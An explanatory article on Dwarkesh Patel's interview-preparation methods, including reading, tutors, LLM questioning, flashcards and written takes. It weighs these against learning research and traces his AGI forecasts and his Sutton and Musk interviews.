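# How Dwarkesh Patel Prepares for Interviews, and How to Use the Method to Learn About AI

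## What does Dwarkesh Patel do before an interview?

Dwarkesh Patel hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, a series of long interviews with AI researchers, scientists, historians and the heads of technology companies. He started it in 2020 as a computer science student at the University of Texas at Austin. His guests have included Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of the AI lab Safe Superintelligence, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of DeepMind, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Patel is not a specialist in most of his guests' fields, so he gives himself a week or two before each interview to learn enough to question someone who has spent a career on the subject.

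Patel has described this preparation several times, but never completely, and nearly everything known about it comes from him. The fullest account is his essay *How I prep for interviews*, published in March 2026 on the website of Mercury, a financial technology company that sponsors his podcast. Mercury's advertisement runs with the October 2025 episode *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. The essay doesn't read like an advertisement, since much of it is about being confused and forgetting things.

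Two outsiders add a little evidence, though neither measured anything. In *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen recalls that Patel "prepared thoroughly" for their conversation in August 2024. A month earlier, Patel went on a show hosted by Dan Shipper, who runs the media company Every, and used Claude to prepare live for an upcoming recording. Claude is a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns from a huge body of text and can answer questions in ordinary language. Shipper's *Dwarkesh Patel's Quest to Learn Everything* is the closest thing to an eyewitness report of Patel's preparation.

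### Choosing the guest

Patel chooses guests by whether he would learn a lot from two weeks of preparing, not whether he would enjoy two hours of chatting, he writes in *Dwarkesh Podcast Progress Update*, a post from August 2024. He repeated this in March 2025 in *AMA*, a question-and-answer episode with Trenton Bricken and Sholto Douglas, two friends who were then researchers at the AI company Anthropic. He told them that influential people often ask to come on, and that he says no more often than not because research fills his days and he wants to enjoy it.

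This loses him fewer listeners than one might think. His most popular guest by far is Sarah Paine, a historian little known outside her field before he interviewed her. David Reich, a geneticist who studies ancient DNA, is second. Zuckerberg and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, rank below both.

Patel sometimes starts studying a subject long before he has a guest. He had been reading about the Second World War for months when he asked on Twitter whom to interview about it, and a reader's recommendation led him to Paine. In January 2026 he began paying for such advice. *Hiring scouts to help me find guests* offers $100 an hour, for five to ten hours a week, to people deeply involved in biology, history, economics, mathematics and physics, or AI and hardware. He wanted experts who could connect their own subject to other questions, an ability he thinks academic papers tend to hide. The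 scouts were also to help him work out what to read.

### Building a curriculum

Before Patel starts learning about a subject, he works out what to read and whom to talk to. He calls this list a curriculum, and he finds making it frustrating because he has to judge what matters in a subject he doesn't yet know.

Preparing is harder for some guests than for others. For a historian or a scientist, Patel reads the books and papers listed on the person's CV and writes down questions as they occur to him. This takes a long time, but he always knows what to read next because the guest's own work is the reading list.

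Much of AI is harder to prepare for because no introductory textbook covers what the leading labs are doing now, and the labs keep much of it secret. Patel gives the example of interviewing Sutskever. He could prepare properly by finding out what Safe Superintelligence is working on, but if that were public, the interview would lose most of its interest. For a conversation with Elon Musk about data centers in orbit, he had to make do with scattered papers on radiators and a spreadsheet he made himself.

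Casual reading won't fill the gap either. In the 2024 update, Patel says that people can learn history by picking up a book whenever they're bored, but nobody stumbles on a deep analysis of solar deployment or of AI models for DNA. Studying those subjects has to become a person's job for some days or weeks.

Where no book exists, a knowledgeable person can stand in for it. In April 2026 Patel wanted to understand how engineers spread the training of one large model over thousands of chips, and a specialist, Horace He, gave him and some friends a private lecture. Patel's *Notes on pretraining parallelisms* praises the way He arranged the topic, as a chain of problems in which each solution creates the next difficulty:

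1. The obvious plan is to put a copy of the whole model on every chip and give each chip a share of the data. Large models don't fit in one chip's memory.
2. So each chip stores only a slice of every layer of the model and collects the other slices when it needs them. With enough chips, moving the slices around takes longer than the arithmetic.
3. So engineers also assign different layers to different groups of chips. Now some chips sit idle at the start and end of every batch of data.

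Patel complains that most explanations list the techniques but not the problem each one solves. A source structured like He's lecture gives a beginner most of a curriculum.

### Reading, and talking to people

Patel then reads, and he warns that it is easy to get through a week of material before discovering that you never understood a basic point beneath it. This happened while he was preparing to interview Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. Patel knew about backpropagation, the procedure that calculates how each weight (an adjustable number inside a neural network) affects the network's error. But after days of reading, he noticed that he couldn't explain how backpropagation works with RL, given that the reward comes from outside the network.

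His remedy is mostly to slow down. In *Human evolution and AI evolution* (2024), Spencer Greenberg, a mathematician who hosts the podcast *Clearer Thinking*, asked him for advice on researching a new topic. Patel answered that a three-hour programming lecture may take a couple of days to follow if you stop at every line that doesn't make sense. He learns most on days when a single problem takes all his time and he feels stupid throughout. Skimming a whole book in a day feels better, but he learns little from it.

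In the 2025 episode, Patel says he also talks to a guest's colleagues to understand the field. He estimates that for an interview with Hassabis he would read most of DeepMind's papers from the previous couple of years and speak to about a dozen AI researchers. In 2024 he persuaded three friends to tutor him: Basil Halperin in economics, Kevin Kiningham in computer hardware and Adam Scherlis in physics. He valued their reading lists as much as the lessons, because an expert can tell a self-taught learner which papers and chapters are important.

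Friends may matter more to Patel's method than his 2026 essay suggests. One of the essay's opening questions is "Who should I talk to?", but after that Patel writes almost entirely about reading, software and writing. A year earlier, he told Bricken and Douglas that the podcast's output came from the two of them and a few others feeding him ideas, in a group chat and in person. He said this was the main reason he had improved, because good episodes let him meet experts, who teach him things that make the next episodes better. A reader can copy the essay's techniques without knowing researchers at Anthropic, but would miss what Patel learns from these friends.

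### Questioning an LLM

An LLM is available to everyone, though, and Patel uses one through much of the day. He asks simple questions, such as why something is so or what to read about it. When a paragraph makes no sense to him, he pastes it in and asks for the missing context. He is confused for most of this time, but a few times a week something suddenly makes sense.

To prepare for a guest, Patel sets up a project in Claude, a workspace that keeps documents available across conversations, and loads it with the guest's books and papers. According to Shipper, when a claim in one of the papers looks wrong to Patel, he puts his objection to Claude. He may have found a blind spot in the guest's thinking or misunderstood the paper, and the two feel the same to him. If Claude points out a step he overlooked, he has cleared up his own confusion without using the guest's time. If the reply is weak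 or doesn't address the objection, he adds the objection to his list for the interview.

He explained the second case to Shipper while preparing to interview David Reich. Knowing that Claude had no good answer to a question made him more interested in asking Reich. This reasoning is largely sound, because a model trained on the published literature and given the guest's papers can usually supply what is settled and written down. A question it can't answer well is more likely to be open, or to have an answer that only the guest knows.

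Some of Patel's questions for Reich turned out to be open. One was why a single group of perhaps 1,000 to 10,000 people, some 50,000 to 60,000 years ago, became the ancestors of everyone native to Eurasia. Reich guessed that the cause was a cultural change that let knowledge build up from one generation to the next. Patel had read enough to see that this didn't explain why the change came so late, since language is far older. Late in 2024, he told Greenberg that he still didn't know.

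A bad answer from a model is only a hint that a question is worth asking, because the answer may be in the literature and the model may have missed it. A fluent wrong answer is worse, because it can persuade Patel to drop a good question and he will never find out. The results also depend on the model. Shipper's interview dates from July 2024, and later models may easily answer a question that Claude couldn't answer then.

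### Flashcards, code and takes

To remember what he learns, Patel uses spaced repetition, which means reviewing flashcards at increasing intervals. A program such as Anki or Mochi schedules the reviews over months and years. He started doing this after interviewing Andy Matuschak, a researcher whose guide explains how to write good cards. Shipper reports that Patel pasted parts of that guide into Claude, added the text he was reading, and had Claude draft the cards. He mainly wanted the cards to cover the points a reader must not miss.

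The cards help with long-term memory, but Patel says in the 2025 episode that they help him most while he is still in the middle of a hard subject. Without them he feels like a general who takes a hill, retreats overnight and has to take the same hill again in the morning. He told Greenberg that he often gets cards wrong that had seemed too trivial to write down. He has recently published some of his sets, including one with practice problems that accompanies *Reiner Pope*, an April 2026 episode about how companies train and run LLMs.

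Patel most values implementing from scratch, which means writing working code for an idea in order to understand it. Coding an algorithm exposes gaps that are easy to miss when reading a description, because a program with a part missing doesn't run. This suits AI well, since a learner can often code a small version of a researcher's method. In other fields he uses blog posts and spreadsheet models as rougher substitutes. Before the Musk interview he made notes and a spreadsheet on orbital data centers, and afterwards he turned the notes into a post, *Notes on Space GPUs*.

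Once he knows enough, he also tries to form a take, a short written position on a question in the field that is specific enough to be wrong. He publishes some of these and explains others to a friend. This helps because he has to make the pieces of evidence fit together. Greenberg read a draft of Patel's essay on companies staffed entirely by AI, and Patel recalled the comments as a polite way of saying that it wasn't clear what he meant. Patel told Greenberg that he understands and remembers far more about the few subjects he has written posts on than about the others.

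### Arriving at questions

Patel collects questions as he reads. He gets bored quickly and has no patience with vague points, so he looks for questions specific enough to force a concrete answer. He has also trained himself not to make assertions during the interview. He prefers to invite the guest to make the point and then push back on it.

That habit is compatible with the advice to arrive with a take, though the two seem to conflict. In *The mission*, a note he wrote around Thanksgiving 2025, Patel compares a guest to the tennis player Roger Federer, whose skill shows only against a decent opponent, not a wall. The take tells Patel where to push, and he doesn't have to recite it first.

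Patel told Bricken and Douglas that learning a field well enough to work in it is much harder than learning enough to ask interesting questions. After a week or two of preparation, he can usually draw insights he doesn't have himself out of a world expert.

### How the account changed

In the August 2024 progress update, Patel wondered whether it was productive at all to read piles of possibly relevant material in the hope of finding questions. He thought that perhaps he should instead spend the two weeks writing his view on the most interesting question in the guest's field, then ask the guest to explain why it was wrong. He had some evidence for this, because his AI interviews had gone much better since he wrote an essay on whether making models bigger would keep improving them.

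Seven months later, Patel no longer voiced this doubt. When Douglas asked how he prepared, Patel said he did the obvious thing, which was to read the books and papers and talk to the colleagues. By March 2026, writing was part of his week of preparation, after the reading and alongside the flashcards and code. He pursued his bigger ambition for the writing in essays that he publishes as work in their own right. In *The mission*, he explains that guests often can't answer a complicated question on the spot, and that he had been getting frustrated at how little he learned from some interviews after more than a week of research.

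A practice missing from one account may still have been part of Patel's preparation. The 2024 update doesn't mention flashcards or studying with LLMs, but he had shown Shipper both a month earlier. Some of the apparent change in his preparation is just a change in what he chose to write about.

Patel said in 2024 that he spent two weeks preparing for each guest. He put it at one to two weeks in 2025 and about a week in 2026. He may have become faster, or the two weeks in 2024 may have included no more study than one week does now. In 2024 he also wrote that less than half of his to-do list for the week was reading or writing. The rest was selling advertisements, checking edits and arranging shoots, and he thought he could record two episodes a week without that work.

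Patel has kept complaining about his memory even as these figures have changed. In December 2024, he was disappointed by how little he knew about fields whose experts he had interviewed. In March 2026, after flashcards had become a regular habit, he still called it "kind of tragic" to compare what he once knew about a topic with what he still remembered.

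## Do these study techniques work?

Patel's regret about his memory isn't much evidence against flashcards, because he recorded his early episodes before he started using them, and he says he has been better at retaining things recently. Psychologists have tested the principles behind flashcards more thoroughly than those behind his other techniques. The research on tutors, LLMs and writing is more mixed, and most of it involves students learning material that a teacher chose.

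### Flashcards

Flashcards combine spacing with retrieval practice, which means recalling something from memory instead of rereading it.

The best-known experiment on retrieval practice is in Henry Roediger and Jeffrey Karpicke's *Test-Enhanced Learning* (2006). Brown University's lecture slides, *03 Mnemonics II*, describe the procedure. Students read a short passage, such as one on sea otters, for seven minutes, then spent another seven either rereading it or writing down what they could remember. They took a test five minutes, two days or a week later.

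| Delay before the final test | Recall after rereading | Recall after a practice test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led to higher scores only on the test five minutes later. In a second experiment, students who read a passage four times remembered 40% of it after a week, while those who read it once and then recalled it three times remembered 61%. The rereaders had expected to remember more. This fits Patel's remark that skimming a book feels better than struggling with one problem but teaches him less.

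The results also support his claim that cards help while he is still studying a subject, since the advantage of testing appeared by the second day.

Alice Latimier, Hugo Peyre and Franck Ramus (2021) combined 29 studies of spacing in *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Benefit of Spacing out Retrieval Practice Episodes on Retention*. Students who spaced their practice scored 0.74 standard deviations higher than those who did the same practice in one block, enough to move an average student past about three-quarters of the comparison group. The researchers found no clear difference between growing intervals and equal ones. The growing intervals in Anki and Mochi save time on cards a learner already knows, but they may not improve memory more than equal ones would.

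Teaching yourself from research papers is harder than remembering a passage. The large trial closest to that task is *The Effect of Spaced Repetition on Learning and Knowledge Transfer in a Large Cohort of Practicing Physicians* (Price et al., 2025), which involved about 26,000 American family doctors. Those who saw questions again at intervals later got 58% of them right, compared with 43% for those who didn't. On new questions about the same material, the scores were 58% and 52%. An interview consists almost entirely of new questions, so the smaller difference is the better guide to how much flashcards can help Patel.

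Cards also help people remember only what somebody put on them. Patel told Clearer Thinking that he has "total amnesia" about his own recorded conversations. Greenberg replied that people can forget the facts of a subject and still keep a general sense of how it works. Patel compared this to a compiled program, which still runs after the programmer has lost the source code. He may have kept that general sense from his early episodes, but nobody has tested whether he did.

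### Writing a good card

The guide that Patel pasted into Claude, Matuschak's *How to write good prompts* (2020), presents spaced repetition as a way to build understanding as well as memory. *Good Prompts Encode Understanding* summarizes his advice as five properties: a card should cover one idea, be precise, bring the same thing to mind every time, be answerable on almost every attempt, and still take some effort.

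A beginner easily breaks the last rule by writing a question that gives away its answer. Matuschak, in *Spaced repetition memory prompts should ensure reviewers must retrieve answers from memory*, warns against these and against yes-or-no questions in particular. Here are two cards about spreading the training of a large model over many chips:

- Bad: "Do engineers split large models across chips because one chip has too little memory?" Answer: "Yes."
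- Good: "Why can't engineers train a very large model by putting a complete copy on every chip?" Answer: "A complete copy doesn't fit in one chip's memory."

A learner can get the first card right for years without being able to explain anything. The second makes the learner supply the reason.

In *Rule of thumb*, Matuschak also recommends writing more cards than seems natural. People tend to write a few broad cards to keep the number down, but this doesn't reduce the amount to learn, and broad cards are harder to review. The example above needs at least one more card, on why storing a slice of every layer on each chip becomes slow when there are many chips.

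This advice raises a problem with Patel's habit of having Claude draft the cards. Breaking an idea into small questions shows learners which parts they still don't understand, and they skip that step when a model writes the cards. *User-Generated Digital Flashcards Yield Better Learning Than Premade Flashcards* (Pan et al., 2023) found that people learned more when they made their own cards. Claude's drafts save time and may catch a point that Patel missed, so a reasonable compromise is to write the cards first and then ask the model what they leave out.

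### Tutors

After three friends had tutored him, Patel wrote in August 2024 that he was "more convinced than ever that Bloom 2 Sigma is real". He was referring to a 1984 essay by Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago. Education Next's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* recounts Bloom's claim that tutoring could raise achievement by two standard deviations, or two "sigmas". An average student with a tutor would do better than about 98% of students in an ordinary class. No school system could afford a tutor for every child, so Bloom wanted cheaper methods that worked nearly as well.

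The figure came from small studies in which schoolchildren spent about three weeks on a new topic, such as probability. No More Marking's *Bloom's famous 2 sigma tutoring paper is incredibly misleading* points out that the gains were real but came from beginners studying a narrow subject for a short time. In one study, the tutors were undergraduates, and two of the grades had so few tutors that each taught three children at once.

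The tutored children also took regular tests and got help with whatever they had missed. Bloom reported that children in full-sized classes gained about one standard deviation from the same kind of tests and corrections. Much of the tutoring effect may therefore have come from the tests and corrections, which don't require a private tutor.

Later reviews found much smaller effects. Kurt VanLehn's 2011 review put the effect of human tutoring at about 0.79 standard deviations and that of tutoring software at about 0.76, according to *Bloom's 2 Sigma Problem in 2026* (2026), an essay by the company iatroX. *The Impressive Effects of Tutoring on PreK-12 Learning* (2020), by Andre Nickow, Philip Oreopoulos and Vincent Quan, combined 96 randomized trials with schoolchildren and found an average effect of 0.37 standard deviations. That would move an average child past about 64% of the comparison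 group, which is a large gain for a school program but less than a fifth of the effect Bloom reported.

None of these trials resembles Patel's lessons. Experts taught him one-on-one, and he was a motivated adult who had chosen the subject. He may well have gained more than a typical schoolchild, but with only three tutors and no comparison, we can't tell whether the gain was two sigma. He also told Clearer Thinking that tutors have explained very simple things to him that he still doesn't understand.

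He also says that a tutor's reading list is worth as much as the lessons. That point is more useful to someone who can't find a regular tutor. The tutoring trials don't test it, since schoolchildren rarely choose what to study, but it makes sense for a self-taught adult, who may spend days on the wrong papers. An expert who would never agree to weekly lessons might still spend twenty minutes recommending the right papers.

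### Help from an LLM

Students who use LLMs can do better during practice but learn less. Bastani, Bastani, Sungu and colleagues (2025) showed this in a trial with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. The students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chat version of GPT-4, a tutoring version, or only their books and notes. The tutoring version was instructed to give hints but not the answer, and teachers had supplied it with solutions and common mistakes.

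Practice scores rose by 48% with the ordinary chatbot and by 127% with the tutor. On a later exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI help, and they didn't notice that they had learned less. Students who had used the tutor did about as well as the group without AI.

In *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller, Klales and colleagues, 2025), Harvard physics students gained more than twice as much from a lesson with a well-designed AI tutor as from a lesson in class. Each of the 194 students took one lesson in class and another at home with the tutor. Instructors had written step-by-step solutions for the tutor and told it to go through them one step at a time. Most students also spent less time on the AI lesson. But they took the test right after the lesson, and Roediger and Karpicke's five-minute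 result shows that an immediate test can mislead.

Both trials gave students set problems. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin studied people more like Patel. They asked 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, to complete tasks using a library they didn't know. Those with an AI assistant didn't finish the tasks significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one.

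Scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. Programmers who had it write the code scored below 40%, while those who asked it only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves scored 65% or more. Everyone chose their own way of working, so the higher-scoring group may have been more curious or more capable to begin with.

Patel's back-and-forth questioning looks most like the conceptual questions in this study, and he has to do the interview himself. His software, though, is closer to the ordinary chatbot in the Turkish trial, because it doesn't make him try to answer before he sees an explanation. He could easily read a clear paragraph from Claude, feel that he understands, and discover during the interview that he doesn't.

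Some of his other uses of LLMs are riskier. Patel told Shipper that a reader who cares about the ideas in a dense book doesn't need the author's exact words and can have an LLM extract the concepts. But that reader skips deciding what matters, which is the judgment a learner most needs to practice. On the same show, he mentioned that an LLM can also quiz you. Research supports this use best, because answering the questions is retrieval practice.

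### Writing takes

Explaining something usually helps people learn it. *Inducing Self-Explanation* (Bisra, Liu, Nesbit and colleagues, 2018) combined 64 reports and found that students who had to explain material to themselves did about 0.55 standard deviations better than those who didn't have to. *The Effects of Writing on Learning in Science, Social Studies, and Mathematics* (Graham, Kiuhara and MacKay, 2020) reviewed 56 experiments with schoolchildren and found that writing improved their learning by an average of about 0.30 standard deviations.

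In these studies a teacher knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer about the future of AI. Writing a take on it can help Patel understand the arguments better, but his conclusion may still be wrong.

Patel's own record begins with his December 2023 essay *Will scaling work?*, in which he asked whether making LLMs bigger would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he described as AI able to automate most cognitive labor. He wrote it as a debate between two invented characters, Believer and Skeptic. Skeptic says that the labs will run out of good training text and that the standard tests mostly reward memorization. Believer answers that performance has improved steadily over a 100-million-fold increase in computing power, and that models may be able to generate their own training data. At the end, Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better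 algorithms and hardware, would produce AGI by 2040, and a 30% chance that Skeptic was right. He also asked readers what he had missed.

Patel thought this essay had improved his AI interviews. It might have, because someone who has written both sides of an argument knows where a guest's answer is weak. But Patel was the only judge, and he was also gaining experience and making friends at the labs. He thanks nine people in the essay for their comments, so he can't easily separate the effect of writing from the effect of having experts correct him.

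His second example is from June 2025. In *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*, Patel (2025) argued that the main thing holding LLMs back was their lack of continual learning, the ability to keep learning while in use, as a person does on the job. He asked readers to imagine teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He said that no student would learn to play this way, but that users have to teach LLMs like this.

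Patel later noted that after his essay came out, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis both called continual learning a major bottleneck. He accepts that they may never have read the essay. Their agreement suggests that an outsider can identify a problem insiders think is important. But AI researchers had already worked on the problem for decades, so Patel didn't discover it, and the lab leaders could also be wrong about how important it is.

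The essay also drew little on his week of reading. He wrote it on a whim in one afternoon, after spending perhaps a hundred hours trying to get LLMs to tidy transcripts and pick clips for the podcast. He seems to have got the idea from building these tools, and writing the essay made him state it clearly.

### Patel's changing forecasts

Patel's forecasts are a harder test of his takes, because he keeps publishing them with dates:

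- In July 2024 he told Shipper that there was a 25% chance of AGI by about 2029 and a 75% chance by about 2050. By AGI he meant a system that could replace a remote worker.
- In June 2025 Patel offered even odds that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by 2028, and that it could learn any white-collar job as easily as a person by 2032.
- In July 2025 he put the chance of AGI by 2040 at 60%, according to Limitless Podcast.
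- In December 2025 Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, expected AGI "in the next decade or two". He now defined it as AI that can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs.
- In November 2026 Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030.

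The changing definitions make the early entries hard to compare, but the last change is clearly large. Some people argued that labs could make rapid progress by training an AI to do AI research and letting millions of copies work out how to make AI learn like a person. Patel called this "super implausible" in December, but accepted it eleven months later. His objection in December was that he couldn't see how a system without a child's learning abilities would solve a problem that people had failed to solve for most of a century.

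Progress in mathematics did much to change Patel's mind. AI had gone from struggling with high-school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours. The philosopher Toby Ord objected that there was little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or opening new fields of mathematics. Patel replied that AI had solved the prize problem without being able to do either. He thinks this point applies even more to AI research, where labs mostly want any method that improves training, and persistent trial and error can find one. He also cites METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. After spending three months inside Anthropic, METR concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speedup.

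Much of this argument appeared in the comments on Patel's own essay in June 2025. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt predicted that AI would probably take over AI research before it matched the best people at learning on the job. Another commenter, who had worked on the forecast *AI 2027*, expected AI that was superhuman at coding to speed up research so much that continual learning would soon follow. Patel had access to the right objection for more than a year, but he accepted it because of the results in mathematics, not because of his reading or writing.

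That isn't necessarily a failure, since it's reasonable to wait for evidence before accepting a dramatic claim. His earlier views also left room for this one. In June 2025, Patel called his probabilities "super wide" and said that superintelligence in 2028 was "totally plausible". He hasn't abandoned the continual-learning essay, either. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), recorded with his general manager Max Farrens, he still says that the missing learning abilities make AI less productive at ordinary jobs, but he now thinks that AI can automate AI research without them.

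The revision shows the value of making a take specific. Because Patel had written down which step he found implausible, a reader can see exactly where he changed his mind and judge whether the new evidence justifies the change. But the revision isn't evidence that his method produces accurate forecasts. In December 2025 he expected that the labs would not have automated all knowledge work by 2030, which is hard to reconcile with what he expects now.

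## What did the preparation produce in the Sutton and Musk interviews?

Patel interviewed Richard Sutton in September 2025 and Elon Musk in February 2026. He has described part of his preparation for each and published an essay on the same subject, so a reader can compare what he studied with what he asked.

### The gap in Patel's understanding of RL

While preparing to interview Sutton, Patel got stuck on how backpropagation works with RL. Knowing the answer makes two of his best questions to Sutton easier to follow.

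When a network learns from examples, a formula turns the difference between its answer and the right one into an error, which backpropagation traces back to the weights. RL provides only a reward. If a robot falls over, no formula connects the fall to any particular weight.

A policy gradient doesn't need such a formula. The network calculates a probability for each action before it picks one, so backpropagation can find how each weight affects the probability of the action it picked. The reward then scales the change:

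*change in a weight = step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken*

The gradient is how fast the logarithm of that probability rises as the weight rises. The step size is a small number the programmer chooses.

Suppose a system has two possible actions, A and B, and one adjustable number, θ. It picks A with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so when θ is 0, each action has a probability of 0.5. If it picks A and gets a reward of 1, θ rises by the step size times the reward times the gradient of log p, which is 1 − p = 0.5. With a step size of 0.2, θ rises by 0.2 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability of A goes from 0.5 to about 0.525. If the reward had been 0, θ wouldn't have changed.

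A single update is noisy because the system observes the reward only for the action it tried, but the average update equals the step size times the slope of the expected reward. If A and B each give a fixed reward, the expected reward is p times A's reward plus (1 − p) times B's. Only p depends on θ, so there is no need to differentiate the environment.

The formula also shows two weaknesses of RL. A system that never happens to take a rewarded action learns nothing. When an LLM gets one reward for an answer thousands of words long, the same number multiplies the gradient for every word, good or bad. Patel asked Sutton about both problems.

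### The argument with Sutton

Sutton helped invent policy gradient methods and won the 2024 Turing Award, computer science's highest prize. His 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* argues that general methods that can use more and more computing power eventually beat methods built on human knowledge. Sutton thinks LLMs are a dead end, though many people cite his essay as a reason to make them bigger.

In the interview *Richard Sutton*, Patel proposed that imitating human text gives an LLM a good prior, a starting sense of which approaches are reasonable. The model then gets some answers right, and RL can build on those. Sutton disagreed. He said a prior is an early guess about the truth, and an LLM has no truth to guess at because nothing in a normal conversation shows whether it said the right thing. Patel answered that LLMs do have a goal, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word).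 Sutton replied that this isn't a goal, because predicting tokens doesn't change the world.

They went over this several times. About twelve minutes in, Patel said he still didn't understand why LLMs were the wrong starting point, and Sutton gave a much clearer answer. He conceded that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be bad, but said that in practice it always had been, because researchers get attached to that knowledge and lose to people whose methods scale. That claim is about the history of AI, so it is easier to check than whether a model really has a goal.

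Patel's question about the size of the reward also took a few attempts. He asked whether RL could take in information as fast as new employees, who become useful by absorbing a huge amount about their clients and company. Sutton restated this as the concern that the reward seems too small to do all the learning. He answered that an agent learns from everything it senses. It also builds what he calls a transition model, a set of beliefs about what will happen if it does something, and it can correct those beliefs whether or not a reward arrives.

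Someone who has worked through the formula can see why Patel asked this question and why Sutton's answer matters, though Patel doesn't say that the question came from the gap he had found in his reading.

In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, an essay published on October 4, Patel (2025) says he understands Sutton's view much better than he did while they were talking. According to his summary, which is easier to follow than the interview, most of the computing power used on an LLM goes into running it for users, and it learns nothing during that time. It learns only in training, mostly from human data, which is hard to get more of. A system that learned on the job wouldn't need a separate training phase, and it would make LLMs obsolete.

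Patel mainly objects that Sutton treats imitation and RL as opposites. He argues that predicting the next token is just RL with episodes one token long. The policy gradient partly supports him. If the action is the word a human wrote and the reward is always 1, the formula becomes the ordinary rule for training on text. But this also shows Sutton's objection, which is that a human chose the action, so the model gets no feedback on what would have happened if it had done something else.

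The practical part of Patel's argument is stronger. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, learned from human Go games and still became better than any human. AlphaZero later did better with no human games, using far more computing power. So human data can be a useful step toward a system that doesn't need it. Building on a talk by Sutskever, Patel compares this to fossil fuels being a step toward solar panels. He expected LLMs to reach AGI first and then to build successors based on Sutton's ideas.

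*On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* mostly blames the confusion on Sutton's use of words like "goal" and "intelligence" in ways that don't match their normal meanings. More usefully for an interviewer, a reader of that review pointed out that Patel meant science and engineering when he talked about intelligence, while Sutton was thinking of infants, and that this became clear only late in the conversation. Almost nineteen minutes in, Sutton said that understanding a squirrel would take us most of the way to understanding human intelligence. Patel could have learned that Sutton held this view at the start by asking him for an example of an intelligent system.

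Listeners who commented on the episode were divided. One accused Patel of missing a basic point and then arguing with a world expert about it. Another thought the interview was unusually good because the two disagreed so often.

The Sutton interview also gave Patel a question for the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, to whom he put Sutton's view in October. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Karpathy's reply that labs are building "ghosts", not animals, because they train models by imitating people rather than by evolution. Sutton has since co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that keep learning from experience. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he says LLMs represent roughly a quarter of intelligence, which is more favorable to LLMs than anything he told Patel.

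### A spreadsheet for data centers in orbit

Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, was acquiring his AI company, xAI, around the time of his interview. He told Patel and John Collison, the president of the payments company Stripe, that space would be the cheapest place to run AI within 36 months. Fortune (2026) reported the prediction the next day. In the right orbit, a solar panel is in sunlight almost all the time and needs no batteries.

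Patel's spreadsheet estimates how much computing power one rocket could carry. It is based on the rule that every watt of computing needs about a watt of solar power and a watt of cooling. He tells readers to assume that all his numbers are wrong, and credits LLMs and several people who talked to him beforehand.

He assumed fairly light solar panels, at 200 watts per kilogram. He had heard that a rack of Nvidia chips weighs about 100 kg without its cooling equipment. The rack draws 132 kilowatts, and he added 10% for communication lasers and other equipment, which gives 1,452 watts per kilogram.

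Cooling is harder in space because there is no air to carry heat away, so a satellite has to radiate it. Patel assumed radiators at 60°C. A perfect radiator at that temperature gives off about 700 watts per square meter, and a good real one about 640. At 2 kg per square meter, the real radiator gives off 320 watts per kilogram. He then set aside a quarter of the satellite's mass for the chassis.

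| Part | Patel's assumption | Mass for 1 megawatt of computing |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels | 200 W/kg | 5,000 kg |
| Radiators | 320 W/kg | 3,125 kg |
| Computers | 1,452 W/kg | 689 kg |
| Chassis | a quarter of the total | 2,938 kg |
| Whole satellite | 85 W/kg | 11,752 kg |

SpaceX wants its Starship rocket to carry 150 tonnes, enough for about 12.8 megawatts of capacity. Patel rounded this down to 10 megawatts. Launching 100 gigawatts in a year would then take 10,000 flights, or more than one an hour. Without the rounding, it would take about 7,800 flights, still nearly one an hour.

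The 100 kg rack looks like the weakest number, since Patel only heard it from someone. Changing the inputs one at a time shows how much it matters:

| Change | Whole satellite | Launches for 100 gigawatts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 W/kg | 7,800 |
| Rack weighs 200 kg | 79 W/kg | 8,400 |
| Rack weighs 1,000 kg | 50 W/kg | 13,300 |
| Solar panels at 100 W/kg | 54 W/kg | 12,300 |
| Solar panels at 30 W/kg | 20 W/kg | 33,000 |

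Doubling the rack's weight increases the number of launches by only 8%, because the computers are about 6% of the satellite. Halving the solar panels' performance increases it by 57%. Patel notes that most missions now use panels that produce about 30 watts per kilogram, so an extra day of preparation would be better spent on solar panels than on racks.

### What Patel asked Musk

In *Elon Musk*, Patel opened by pointing out that energy is only 10–15% of a data center's cost and that most of the rest is chips, which would be harder to repair in orbit. Musk replied that the problem was getting enough electricity, because output outside China is nearly flat.

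So Patel turned to the land that solar panels would need. Panels on the ground average about a quarter of their peak output, so a terawatt of steady power needs four terawatts of panels, which would cover about 1% of the United States. Musk told him to try getting the permits. He also said a panel produces about five times as much power in space. Patel's notes support this, since sunlight there is about 40% stronger and lasts about four times as long.

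When Patel asked about chips that fail, Musk said that companies could find the bad ones by running the chips on the ground first, and that the rest are reliable. Patel didn't challenge this right away, but he objected in a later post that the chips are the most expensive part and would do no useful work while engineers tested them, packed them into a satellite and launched it.

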